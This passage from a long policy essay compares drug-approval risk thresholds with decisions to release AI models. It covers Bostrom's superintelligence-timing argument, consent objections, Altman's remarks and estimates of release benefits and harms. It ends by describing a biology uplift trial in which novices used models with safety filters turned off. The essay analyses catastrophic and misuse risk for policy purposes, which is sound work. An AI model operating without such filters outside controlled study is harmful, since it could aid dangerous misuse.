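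The 2017 version was tested on ten real cancer trials, and its best designs differed greatly from the planned ones in some trials and almost not at all in others. A trial in glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, was planned with 400 patients and a false-approval rate of 5%, already double the usual figure. The model's best design had 104 patients and a rate of 47.5%. For stage III colon cancer, the planned and best designs were nearly the same, and for one trial in early prostate cancer, the model gave a stricter rate of 0.9%.

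These results depend heavily on the estimated chance, before any trial, that a drug works. When that chance falls from 35% to 20% for a brain cancer drug, the best false-approval rate drops from 48% to 19% and the best trial grows from 152 patients to 268. In the 2015 model, increasing the chance from 50% to 60% for a pancreatic cancer drug raises the best false-approval rate from 27.9% to 51.2%. A company and a regulator could easily disagree by that much about a new drug's chances.

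The result depends just as much on the assumed harm. With toxicity set to zero, a regulator following the 2017 version would approve most experimental drugs after very little testing, because patients in the model lose nothing by taking a useless drug that is no worse than their current treatment. Real patients would still lose time and money, and the model leaves out financial costs. Underestimating side effects would likewise make the approval standard too lenient.

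At the 47.9% rate for brain cancer, about half of the approved drugs would not work. Companies might also respond by developing weaker drugs, since a useless one would have nearly an even chance of reaching the market. That would lower the proportion of drugs that work, which would make the model's recommended standard stricter. One proposed remedy is an approval that expires unless later data confirm the benefit. This resembles accelerated approval and would share its weakness, which is that companies often finish confirmatory trials late.

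Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles built a rival model with 14 factors, including how many other drugs are in development and how quickly doctors would notice that an approved drug does not work. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *A Tool to Make FDA Drug Approval Practices Transparent*, the model gave false-approval rates of 6.3% for HIV drugs, 4.6% for breast cancer drugs and 2.3% for high blood pressure drugs. The researchers attribute much of the difference between their breast cancer rate and the earlier 17.6% to effects that build up over time, such as the delay before a good drug replaces a bad one that was approved.

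All three models support a more lenient standard for severe diseases with poor treatments. Their results differ too much for a regulator to take a number from any of them, but they could help check whether a decision makes sense. For example, an official who refuses a drug for a fatal disease can work out how large *H* would have to be to justify the refusal, and consider whether that value is plausible.

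### What the number of patients changes

In the 2015 model, a drug for millions of people needs to meet the same bar as a drug for thousands, because the number of patients multiplies the damage from both mistakes and cancels out of *H*/(*H* + *B*). The number of patients does affect how much testing is worthwhile.

Two diseases with a severity of 0.07 both have a bar of 50%, but the best trial for each depends on how many people have the disease. For a disease with 500,000 patients, the best trial has 2,236 patients in each arm and a false-approval rate of 1.8%. Pneumonia caused by respiratory syncytial virus has about 15,000 American patients, and its best trial has 1,491 patients per arm and a false-approval rate of 4.5%. The arm that takes the drug would already include a tenth of everyone with the disease, so giving more of them a possibly useless drug would do more harm than the extra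 accuracy could prevent. The smaller trial also rejects more drugs that work. Above roughly 200,000 patients, the best false-approval rate hardly changes.

The 2017 version also accounts for how quickly a trial can recruit patients. Patients with late-stage lung and pancreatic cancer have similarly poor prospects, with expected survival of 19 and 16 months, but lung cancer has nearly ten times as many patients. A lung cancer trial can enrol 419 patients a year, compared with 120 for pancreatic cancer. The best lung cancer trial therefore enrols twice as many patients as the best pancreatic cancer trial, in a little over half the time. Its false-approval rate is 9.7%, compared with 26.6% for pancreatic cancer, because patients gain less from a lenient standard when evidence comes quickly.

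### The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials

In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance that would allow this kind of calculation. It covers Bayesian trials, in which researchers start with an estimate of the drug's effect, called a prior, and update it with the trial's results. The draft is not binding, and a 2.5% limit on false positives remains the default for conventional trials.

For a Bayesian trial, a company and the agency could instead agree on a minimum probability that the drug's effect exceeds a chosen size. If any effect above zero counts as working, the simple rule would set that minimum at *H*/(*H* + *B*). The draft also allows criteria that minimise the expected loss from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones, and these criteria may take account of how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist. This is essentially Montazerhodjat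 and Lo's method. However, the draft's example of a minimum probability is 98%, and the law still requires substantial evidence that a drug works. A drug with a 10% chance of working seems unlikely to meet that requirement, even if the simple rule would approve it.

In March 2026 the statisticians Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek welcomed the agency's draft in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*. Under the draft, the agency no longer insists on controlling the false-approval rate when the prior draws on substantial earlier evidence, which they called a major break with the past. Their main worry was that companies could choose an optimistic prior. They recommended that companies state the prior clearly, let reviewers see how much it affects the result, and agree the criteria for success in advance. Changing the prior by ten percentage points raised the figure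 for pancreatic cancer from 27.9% to 51.2%, which suggests how much a company could gain from an optimistic prior.

### Asking patients how much risk they would take

Researchers use surveys to find out how patients weigh a benefit against a harm, because statistics on disease do not show this. They often express the answer as a maximum acceptable risk, the highest added chance of a particular harm that patients would accept for a particular benefit.

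In the threshold method, an interviewer describes a treatment with a fixed benefit and keeps raising the risk until the patient declines. A patient who accepts a 2% chance of serious infection but refuses 3% has a maximum acceptable risk between the two. The method is easy to follow, but the starting risk can influence the maximum the patient reports.

In a discrete-choice experiment, patients choose repeatedly between two hypothetical treatments that differ in several features, such as the chance of remission, the risk of cancer, and whether the drug is a tablet or an infusion. Patients don't have to name the maximum risk they would accept. Researchers use the choices to estimate how much patients value each feature, then calculate the maximum acceptable risk by dividing the value of the benefit by the value lost with each percentage point of risk. If a better chance of remission is worth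 ten units and each percentage point of infection risk subtracts five, the maximum acceptable risk of infection is 2%.

*Benefit-Risk Trade-offs and Patient Preferences for Therapy Selection in Ulcerative Colitis* reports a survey, held in several countries, of how much added risk patients would accept for better treatment of this bowel disease, which causes bleeding and diarrhoea. To raise the chance of remission from 20% to 40%, patients would on average accept an added risk of 2.0% for serious infection, 1.4% for blood clots or 0.7% for cancer. Among 1,000 patients, the cancer figure means accepting seven more cancers for 200 more remissions. Patients would even accept an added cancer risk of 0.2% to take a tablet instead of having an infusion.

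Doctors may accept a different level of risk than patients do. *Risk-Benefit of IBD Drugs* surveyed 146 physicians about inflammatory bowel disease. About half accepted a cancer risk of up to 1% over five years, but nearly a quarter accepted none. The two surveys asked different questions, so the difference in their results does not prove that doctors are more cautious than patients. Still, a doctor who accepts no added risk of cancer would refuse a trade-off that the average patient in the colitis survey would accept.

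Averages also hide disagreement among patients. *Patient preferences for maintenance therapy in Crohn’s disease*, another discrete-choice experiment, found that most patients wanted the treatment most likely to keep them in remission. A smaller group preferred to avoid infection and cancer even if that made remission less likely.

In *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023) showed how much such differences can matter. They combined a discrete-choice survey of heart-failure patients with Montazerhodjat and Lo's method, which Chaudhuri, Lo and others had already applied to weight-loss devices. If it worked, their hypothetical device would give patients an extra year of life with marked limits on physical activity. It would also raise the risk of death within 30 days by 0.5 percentage points and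 the risk of complications by 10 points.

On average, the patients' answers implied that wrongly approving the device would be 3.5 times as bad for them as wrongly rejecting it. By the simple rule, the device would need a 78% chance of working to justify approval. In a trial with 600 patients per arm, the best false-approval rate was 3.2%, only slightly more lenient than the convention. For the patients most willing to take risks, many of whom already had a heart device, the best rate was 9.4%. The most cautious patients would have been worse off with the device even if it worked, so no trial result could have justified approving it for them.

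The best rate also depended on how much the device raised complications. For the average patient, it was 7.7% if complications rose by 5 points instead of 10. If they rose by 15 points, the average patient would not have wanted the device at all. The FDA and several device manufacturers funded the study, and some of the authors worked for those manufacturers. Its assumptions therefore deserve a close look, although the main result hardly favours looser standards.

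Surveys like these can replace a regulator's guess about how much patients value a year of life or want to avoid a stroke. They help estimate *B* and *H* but not *p*, because they don't measure whether a treatment works or how often it causes harm. The choices are also hypothetical, and many people find it hard to picture the difference between risks of 0.2% and 0.7%.

Patients' answers may depend on how ill they are when researchers ask. One patient interviewed for the British study *Advanced therapy options, choice, access, and treatment empowerment for inflammatory bowel disease* said, "If you're ill you're willing to take more chances and risks." Someone in the middle of a severe attack knows best how bad the disease is, but may give too little thought to a cancer that could appear years later. A regulator that relies on one survey is choosing, perhaps without noticing, whether to use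 the views patients hold during an attack or those they hold when they are well.

When patients disagree about how much risk to accept, a regulator could base its limit on those willing to accept the most, since more cautious patients can decline the drug. That works only if patients understand the odds and the harm falls on those who choose the treatment. An AI model might harm people who never use it, so a survey of its users could leave out many of the people at risk.

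## Deciding whether the medical rule applies to an AI release

Drug regulators tolerate more risk when patients are badly off and have no good alternative. This works partly because the patients themselves take the risk and can refuse it. An AI release puts members of the public at risk who can't refuse, so the same rule is harder to justify for AI, even though a powerful model might help cure terrible diseases. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares AI with medicines, food, nuclear power and aviation, and concludes that no other sector resembles it in all its key features. It singles out AI's potential for large, irreversible and hard-to-predict harm to the public, with effects that cross borders.

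### Four questions about who bears the risk

Whether the medical rule applies depends partly on whether the person at risk also benefits. A cancer patient may accept a one-in-fifty chance of dying from a drug because the cancer will probably kill her anyway, but her illness gives her neighbour no reason to accept the same chance.

Has that person consented? Surgeons may not operate on an unwilling adult, however good the odds, because the patient may care about things that a life-expectancy calculation leaves out.

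Is there a severe unmet need? Without one, the person at risk has a lot to lose and little to gain.

Whether the medical rule applies to an AI release depends partly on whether use can be limited to the people who need it. If the FDA had let natalizumab return to the market without restrictions, many people with milder disease would have risked a brain infection for a smaller benefit.

| Product | Does the person at risk benefit? | Have they consented? | Severe unmet need? | Can use be confined? |
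|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drug | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes, by prescription |
| Childhood vaccine | Yes, but most children would have stayed well without it | Parents consent for them | Seldom in rich countries, often in poor ones | Yes, by age and region |
| General chatbot | Users do, but victims of an attack may not | Users only | For a minority of users | Hardly, once anyone can sign up |
| Model for research on one disease | Patients may, but most others at risk do not | No | Yes, if the disease is grave and hard to treat | Largely, if only vetted researchers have access |

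The answers to all the questions are favorable for the cancer drug, so the severity of the disease can justify a high risk. The vaccine usually fails only the question about need, which is why regulators hold it to a stricter standard.

For the chatbot, the answers depend on the harm. If the chatbot gives bad advice about a rash, it harms someone who chose to use it and expected to benefit, much as a side effect harms a patient. If it helps someone start an epidemic, the victims include people who have never used it, like the non-patients whom the FDA considers when it reviews opioids. A developer therefore has to ask the four questions separately for each serious harm.

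The research model comes closest to the cancer drug, although its safeguards could fail and its biological capabilities could harm outsiders. Suppose 500 laboratories could do nearly all the useful work on a new antibiotic. Giving them the model would secure most of the benefit for patients with resistant infections. Releasing it to 700 million people would add little for those patients and create much more opportunity for misuse. The severity of a disease is therefore a good argument for giving access to researchers but not to everyone.

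Even for the laboratories, the model only brings a treatment closer. Patients still have to wait for trials, and regulators will still judge the drug on its own benefits and risks. If the model shortens a ten-year search by one year, the benefit of releasing it is only that the cure arrives a year sooner.

Confining a release can also do harm. Someone who lives a day's journey from the nearest doctor may badly need medical advice and have no source of it but a chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to hospitals would exclude the people who need it most. The withdrawal of RotaShield from poor countries was a similar mistake.

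A bad answer to one of these questions means the developer cannot rely on the medical rule and needs some other reason why strangers should bear the risk. The release may still be acceptable, since few people would ban cars, power stations or aircraft, which all endanger people who have not agreed to the risk.

### Small gains for many people and grave losses for a few

One possible reason is that the total gains exceed the total losses. Philosophers disagree about whether small benefits to many people can ever outweigh a grave harm to one.

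T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known case against it in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon holds that the station must rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. Scanlon compares complaints person by person instead of adding them up, and no single viewer's complaint about missing part of the match comes close to Jones's complaint about being left in agony.

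On this view, no number of saved minutes could justify leaving one person to a grave injury. But almost any large project will injure someone. Builders die putting up television masts, and nobody thinks that this makes television wrong. Scanlon allows useful activities that carry such risks if people take reasonable precautions. Whether an AI release is acceptable then depends mostly on what safeguards the developer could have added and how much they would have cost.

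In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross defends adding up harms of every size, and argues that preventing enough headaches could outweigh a death. His best evidence is that people already accept some deaths for the sake of convenience. A lower speed limit would save lives, and its main drawback would be longer journeys for a great many drivers, yet most people do not think it wrong to keep the higher limit.

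Full aggregation can justify a lot of harm. If a release saved 700 million people one minute of paperwork a week, it would save about 69,000 years annually. If an hour saved were worth an hour of life, and each death cost 40 years, the release could kill about 1,700 people a year before the losses exceeded the gains. An hour saved on paperwork is probably worth far less than an hour of life, but even at a tenth of the value, the gains would outweigh about 170 deaths a year.

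Alex Voorhoeve takes a position between these two in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). He thinks it is right to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden instead of saving one person from death, but wrong to let that person die to spare any number of people a very minor harm. He explains this by arguing that a claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Someone may reasonably save themselves from being bedridden for life instead of saving a stranger from dying, but could not reasonably let the stranger die to avoid a headache.

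For a general-purpose model, this means deciding which benefits count before adding them up. When the harm in question is death, minutes saved on email don't count, but strokes prevented and fatal diseases cured do, and these can be added together. A developer who accepted this view would have to justify a dangerous release by its largest benefits and explain why a narrower release could not deliver them. Critics object that it is hard to say how strong a claim must be to count. For example, it is unclear whether the loss of a finger should count when weighed against a death.

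All three views are easiest to apply when someone knows who will be harmed. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick considers what changes when nobody does. In his example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are given one of two vaccines. The first will save every child but leave each with a permanent limp. The second has a 999 in 1,000 chance of protecting each child completely, but if it fails, the child will die. Frick would choose the second vaccine, although about 1,000 children will probably die, because it gives each child better prospects. If doctors could identify those 1,000 children in advance, he would choose the first, because the identified children would otherwise face certain death so that others could walk normally.

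Under Frick's form of "before-the-fact" contractualism, the decision-maker must be able to justify a policy to each person by that person's prospects when the decision is made. Small benefits can count if they go to the people who bear the risk. Suppose a release lowers someone's yearly chance of dying by three in a million through better medical care and raises it by one in a million through the danger of an attack. That person has reason to accept the release. Someone with no internet connection and no access to the better care gets only the added danger, and so has reason to object.

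The approach has a weakness when the harm could strike everyone at once. A one-in-a-million chance that all eight billion people die gives each person the same risk of death as the near-certainty that 8,000 people die in separate accidents. Most people would consider the first far worse, because it could also end everything they hope will outlast them.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson starts from the premise that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others. He argues that this right can be overridden only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic can qualify because drivers endanger one another and nearly everyone gains from transport, but a chemical plant that poisons a village for the benefit of a distant city cannot. An AI release might qualify if the people it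 endangers also share in its benefits, but a large total gain would not be enough on its own.

A developer can offset a grave danger to non-users with minutes of convenience for users only under full aggregation. Someone who rejects full aggregation can still defend many releases, but has to show that the people at risk also gain or that some of the gains are serious enough to be weighed against a death.

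### Bostrom's case for risky surgery

The strongest argument for tolerating a high risk from AI relies on large gains rather than small ones. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. The operation may kill the patient, who will die of the disease without it. Bostrom argues that everyone is in a similar position, because everyone will die eventually, as about 170,000 people do every day. Superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

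His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure *x*, launching increases life expectancy when

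(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so *x* can be as high as 97%. This is the simple rule for approving a drug with different numbers. The harm is 40 years and the benefit 1,360, so the launch needs a better than 40/1,400, or 2.9%, chance of success.

The result depends on the size of the benefit, as it did for the cancer drugs. By the calculations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the limit would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years of life. The limit also falls if people care less about years in the distant future. When each year of life counts for 3% less than the one before, Bostrom's formula gives a limit of about 44% for the 1,400-year case. He also considers people who value an extra decade less when they already expect to live for centuries, and are therefore more cautious.

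Waiting could make the launch safer, but some people would die in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model, 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, which corresponds to an average remaining life of 40 years. Suppose the risk of failure starts at 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting cuts the risk by two percentage points, but the deaths that year roughly offset this gain, so the best delay is only about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, each year of research removes more risk, and the best delay is 9.4 years. If it starts at 5%, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately.

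The assumed death rate is too high for the early years, which makes waiting look more harmful than it is. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. That is 0.8% of the world's population, less than a third of the rate in the model. Most of the people who have 40 years left will die towards the end of that time, not at a steady rate from now on. With the real rate, a year's delay in the 20% case would do less than a third as much harm as good, and it would be worth waiting well beyond eight months. Bostrom puts a healthy 20-year-old's yearly risk of death at 0.05% to 0.08%, so waiting does them very little harm.

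Bostrom recognises that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier launch, while people who are young and comfortable can wait longer. Giving extra weight to those who are worse off would therefore favour an earlier date. This applies the medical rule to everyone at once. Doctors can operate on the heart patient without operating on the healthy 20-year-old, but a launch exposes both to its risks.

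Bostrom also sees a reason to pause after the system has been built, because researchers could then study the real system instead of guessing what it will be like, and safety would improve quickly for a while. In many of his scenarios, the best pause at this stage lasts months or a few years. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". So even an argument for accepting a very high risk supports delaying a release when brief testing could reduce that risk substantially. Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less careful developers or into secret military projects.

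Bostrom's argument does well on two of the four questions, benefit and need. The people at risk would gain enormously if the launch succeeded and everyone had access to the treatments, and no existing medicine stops ageing. The argument does badly on consent and confinement, because nobody could opt out of the risk.

The argument also offers little support for releasing an ordinary frontier model. Bostrom sets the benefit equal to a cure for ageing, much as the 2015 drug model assumed that an effective drug would remove the whole burden of a disease. If a release gave everyone one extra day of healthy life, the same formula would allow only a 1 in 14,600 risk of human extinction. That is an expected loss of about 550,000 lives, which most people would find unacceptable in exchange for one extra day each. If the release brought superintelligence closer, the developer could count part of the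 benefit of curing ageing, but would also have to count part of the danger.

### Consent and future people

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never discusses consent. A heart patient decides about his own operation, but the people who launch superintelligence would decide for everybody. Häggström thinks they should first get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

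Häggström developed the point before Bostrom's paper appeared, in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). In his example, a taxi driver asks a family whether he should jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse. Häggström points out that the driver at least asks, whereas the head of an AI company who releases a potentially catastrophic model has asked hardly any of the people it might kill. He grants that an AI model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it also endangers far more people.

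Individual consent cannot work for a risk that affects everyone, because one person's refusal would stop the project. Häggström cites Hansson's point that anything weaker than a veto should not be called informed consent, because people could not opt out. Häggström instead proposes collective consent through elections in which voters understand the risks of AI and parties campaign on them. This would be more like passing a law than like a patient signing a consent form. The decision would have some legitimacy, but people who voted against it would still face the danger.

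Deciding not to release an AI also affects people who have not agreed to that decision. An 80-year-old with heart failure might want to take Bostrom's gamble, but a majority of younger voters could deny her the chance. If killing people is worse than letting them die, denying her that chance may be less serious than endangering people who have not accepted the risk. Most medical ethics assumes that killing is worse, which is why doctors may not take one patient's organs to save five others.

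Bostrom also explicitly leaves out people who do not yet exist, and his note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that a full judgement would have to include other factors. This omission matters a great deal because extinction would prevent all future births, and Häggström reports an earlier estimate by Bostrom that Earth could still be home to 10 million billion people. With that many possible lives at stake, even a delay of centuries could be worthwhile if it made extinction slightly less likely, as Bostrom showed in 2003.

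Not everyone accepts that we owe anything to people who might never be born. Häggström has some sympathy for the idea but thinks the case for caution doesn't depend on it, because the danger to people alive now is serious enough. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one participant worried that people would quote the surgery comparison in favour of speed while ignoring everything the calculation leaves out. Someone replied in defence of the narrower approach, describing it as one part of a more complete moral view.

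Häggström also doubts that people want what Bostrom's calculation recommends. He guesses that most would refuse even a 1% risk of being killed in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, but he cites no survey. The colitis patients who accepted an added cancer risk for a better chance of remission suggest that people will trade some risk for a large benefit, though those patients were already ill and were deciding only for themselves.

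According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was willing in 2023 to accept up to a 2% chance of human extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release. If 35 releases each carried a separate 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct by the end.

### Altman's "some bad things"

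Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) reported on an interview with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that Politico published on 4 October 2026. Altman said the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI and the freedom it gives people. According to The Business Times' *‘Should accept some bad things happening’*, he would not give up those benefits to rule out major hacks, scams or other misuse, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than harm.

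But he is unwilling to accept "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control to AI, according to The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things* adds that he supports tougher rules in some areas and agreed with a recent call to slow the most advanced development. His claim is therefore much narrower than Bostrom's, since it concerns ordinary harms from widely available AI rather than a risk to everyone's life.

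The medical rule gives Altman's position very little support. Some victims of the scams he mentions use AI and benefit from it, but a retired man who loses his savings to a cloned voice may never have used it, and he did not consent to the risk. Most users have no severe need that only the newest model can meet, although some do. Altman also opposes confining the technology, because he wants it in as many hands as possible.

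Critics focused on consent and on who would be harmed. According to Cybernews' *Planes crashing, Teslas killing pedestrians*, Illinois governor JB Pritzker said that Altman should not decide which bad things humanity must accept. Senator Bernie Sanders asked whether the bad things included mass unemployment or extinction. That question partly overlooks the limit Altman had set. But Altman had not said how likely a catastrophe would have to be before he refused a release, or whether a hack that shut down hospitals would count as one.

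Altman's better argument does not depend on medicine. If a single laboratory kept powerful AI to itself to prevent misuse, it would also decide who received the benefits, and he calls that an unacceptable trade-off. Concentrated power is a good reason to be wary of restricting access, and one that drug regulators seldom have to consider. But developers have many options between one laboratory's monopoly and access for everyone, such as giving the most dangerous abilities only to vetted users in many countries.

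Safeguards can reduce scams even if they can't eliminate them. Society accepts some road deaths but still requires seat belts. Likewise, if a safeguard would prevent half the scams with little burden on honest users, the total good that AI does is no reason to leave the safeguard out. If Altman is right that the good far exceeds the bad, releasing AI is better than banning it, but a particular release may still have too few safeguards, and the retired man may still have been treated unfairly.

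### Why medical software gets more scrutiny for severe conditions

Medical software appears to follow the opposite rule from drugs. In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published a system that classifies such software by the patient's condition and by how directly the software affects care. Category IV software has the greatest potential effect on patients and calls for the most scrutiny.

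| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software guides the next steps in care | Software only informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A program that diagnoses strokes from brain scans belongs in category IV, because a wrong answer could delay treatment past the few hours in which it works. One that diagnoses a mild skin complaint belongs in category II, since a mistake might mean another week of itching. Drug regulators use the severity of a condition to judge how much the patient stands to lose without the product. For software, severity also indicates how much the patient stands to lose if the product is wrong.

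The two rules are compatible because the software categories determine how much checking a product needs, while the drug rule concerns how much risk a regulator should accept once the checking is done. Suppose doctors on a night shift miss 15 strokes in every 100 and a program misses five. A regulator should demand strong evidence that the program misses only five, since each missed stroke could kill or disable someone. Once it has that evidence, the regulator should approve the program even though it will still miss some strokes.

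A developer who argues that a model must be released because people will use it for grave problems has therefore also given a reason to test it more thoroughly. This argument is harder to apply to a chatbot, because the forum's categories start from the manufacturer's statement of what the software is for, and people may ask the same chatbot about a recipe and about chest pain. When a manufacturer says its software covers several conditions, the forum assigns it the highest category that any of them would require. By that standard, a chatbot whose maker promoted it for diagnosing everything from rashes to strokes would need as much scrutiny as the program that reads brain scans.

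## Estimating the benefit and the harm a release adds

To weigh a release, a developer needs separate estimates of the benefit and the harm it would add, given the models people can already use. The benefit is easier to estimate but easy to exaggerate.

### What users would lose without a new model

Economists can value a free product by asking people how much money they would want to go without it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked each of about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up every AI tool, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for a month in return for a sum chosen at random between $1 and $500. The answers implied that the average user would want $124.50 a month, or $172 billion a year for 115 million users.

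The typical user values AI at much less than the $124.50 average. Half would give it up for about $11 a month, while 12% of those asked refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, those who refused contribute $60 of the average, so nearly half of the measured benefit goes to about one user in eight. Their true share may be larger, because some of them might have wanted thousands.

The $172 billion is the benefit of all AI tools together, not of any single release, because the survey asked about losing every tool at once. Someone who lost only one could switch to another. The average respondent already used 2.6 products, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

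A developer should instead ask how much better the new model is than the existing ones, and how soon another company will match it. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a new model raises the average user's monthly value by 2%, or $2.50. For 115 million users, the improvement is worth about $290 million a month. If a competitor releases an equally good model three months later, the first release has added about $860 million, which is half a percent of the $172 billion in value that users already get each year.

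The same reasoning gives the cost of a delay. If the developer spends an extra month on tests, users lose one month of the improvement, worth $290 million. Much of that loss is minor and temporary, such as a report that takes an hour longer with the old model, but some of it is permanent. If the new model would have helped doctors recognise strokes, releasing it later doesn't help a patient who died of a missed stroke during that month, and the developer should count that death in full.

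An update to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's web page *What is generative AI worth?* put the total value to users at $183 billion a year in July 2026. All of the growth since March came from new users, and the average value per user fell slightly. A rising total is therefore poor evidence that each new model is worth more to the people who use it. The models released in those months may still have added value, since people who start late may value AI less and pull the average down.

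### Faster programming and finished software

Some of the best measurements of what AI adds to people's work come from programming. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year, as measured by pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that by April 2026, the 802 company developers it followed were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

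AI probably caused only part of that increase. When He and colleagues removed the effect of changes that affected the whole company in the same month, their main estimate fell to 1.46 times. Two other methods, which compared each developer only with colleagues who had not yet started using AI, gave average increases of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice. They also regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company paid for unlimited use of the tools and encouraged experiments.

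Some of the burden fell on reviewers. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed dropped from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human commented on from 39% to 21%. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, so quality does not seem to have collapsed. But some defects take years to appear, and nobody measured how useful the extra code was.

The extra output shrinks further before it reaches the public. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers who had adopted every generation of AI tool wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, but they saved 180% more changes, worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more finished versions of their software. The number of new apps rose in four app stores, but the total use of new apps did not.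 The added apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the steps people still do themselves. Suppose a project takes ten days, four for writing code and six for planning, reviewing and testing. An AI tool that writes code four times as fast cuts the project to seven days, so a team can finish 43% more projects. Even if the tool wrote the code instantly, the project would still take six days, and the team could finish only 67% more. A better model would therefore add little until it also sped up the other steps.

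Estimating what one release contributes is harder still. He and colleagues tried to separate the effects of three Anthropic models that came out during their study. As a check, they added a made-up release date in August 2025, which appeared to raise output as much as the real ones did. They concluded that they could not tell from the data what any of the models had contributed. Demirer and colleagues could at least compare generations of tools. Autonomous agents raised the total gain in saved changes from 140% to 180%, so programmers saved only about a sixth more changes than they had with the earlier tools. An AI developer that claimed the whole 180% for the newest agents would be counting benefits that programmers already had.

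### Finding software flaws before attackers do

A small group of users can sometimes produce a large benefit for everyone else. When a security team uses a model like Google's Big Sleep to find a flaw in a web browser, everyone who installs the repaired version is safer, including people who have never used AI.

To estimate this benefit, a developer should count the attacks the model prevents rather than the flaws it finds. Suppose a new model finds 200 serious flaws that existing models miss. Without it, attackers would have exploited ten of them before anyone repaired them, and each attack would have caused $100 million of damage. If users install the repairs for five of those ten flaws in time, the model prevents five attacks and saves $500 million. The other 190 flaws add nothing to the total, because nobody would have exploited them.

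That is more than half of the $860 million from the consumer example. A few hundred security teams could find the flaws, whereas the consumer benefit requires giving 115 million people access. Delay also does more lasting damage here, because a hospital can't recover a week lost to an attack that a repair would have stopped, while an office worker can still write a report next month.

The same model could help attackers find flaws. If it is available to everyone, the developer has to count the attacks it enables as a separate harm rather than just subtract them from the benefit. With only the net figure, nobody can distinguish a release that prevents ten attacks and causes nine from one that prevents one and causes none, even though in the first case nine organisations suffer attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

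### Building an estimate of harm link by link

Rare attacks have too few past cases for anyone to estimate their probability from records alone. A risk model breaks an attack into factors that experts can estimate separately. The usual factors are the number of people who would try, how often each would try, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Their product is the expected harm per year. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) uses a similar model with six steps for criminals who attack large corporations.

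The following example covers ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. All the figures are invented.

| | With the models already available | After the new release |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 220 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 11 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 6% |
| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $200 million | $290 million |

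The release adds $90 million a year, or 45%, although no single link has grown by more than a fifth. Small changes also build up within a link. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 55% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 5% of the time. Raising each step's success rate to 57% raises the total to 6%.

The table assumes that every group can use the new model freely. If the developer's safeguards kept three-quarters of the groups from using it, the added damage would fall to about $23 million. The developer would then need evidence that the safeguards work that well against determined criminals and would keep working after release.

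### A trial with novices in a laboratory

For biological attacks, the most disputed link is whether a model helps an untrained person succeed. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that is common in laboratories. Half the participants had only the internet, and the other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

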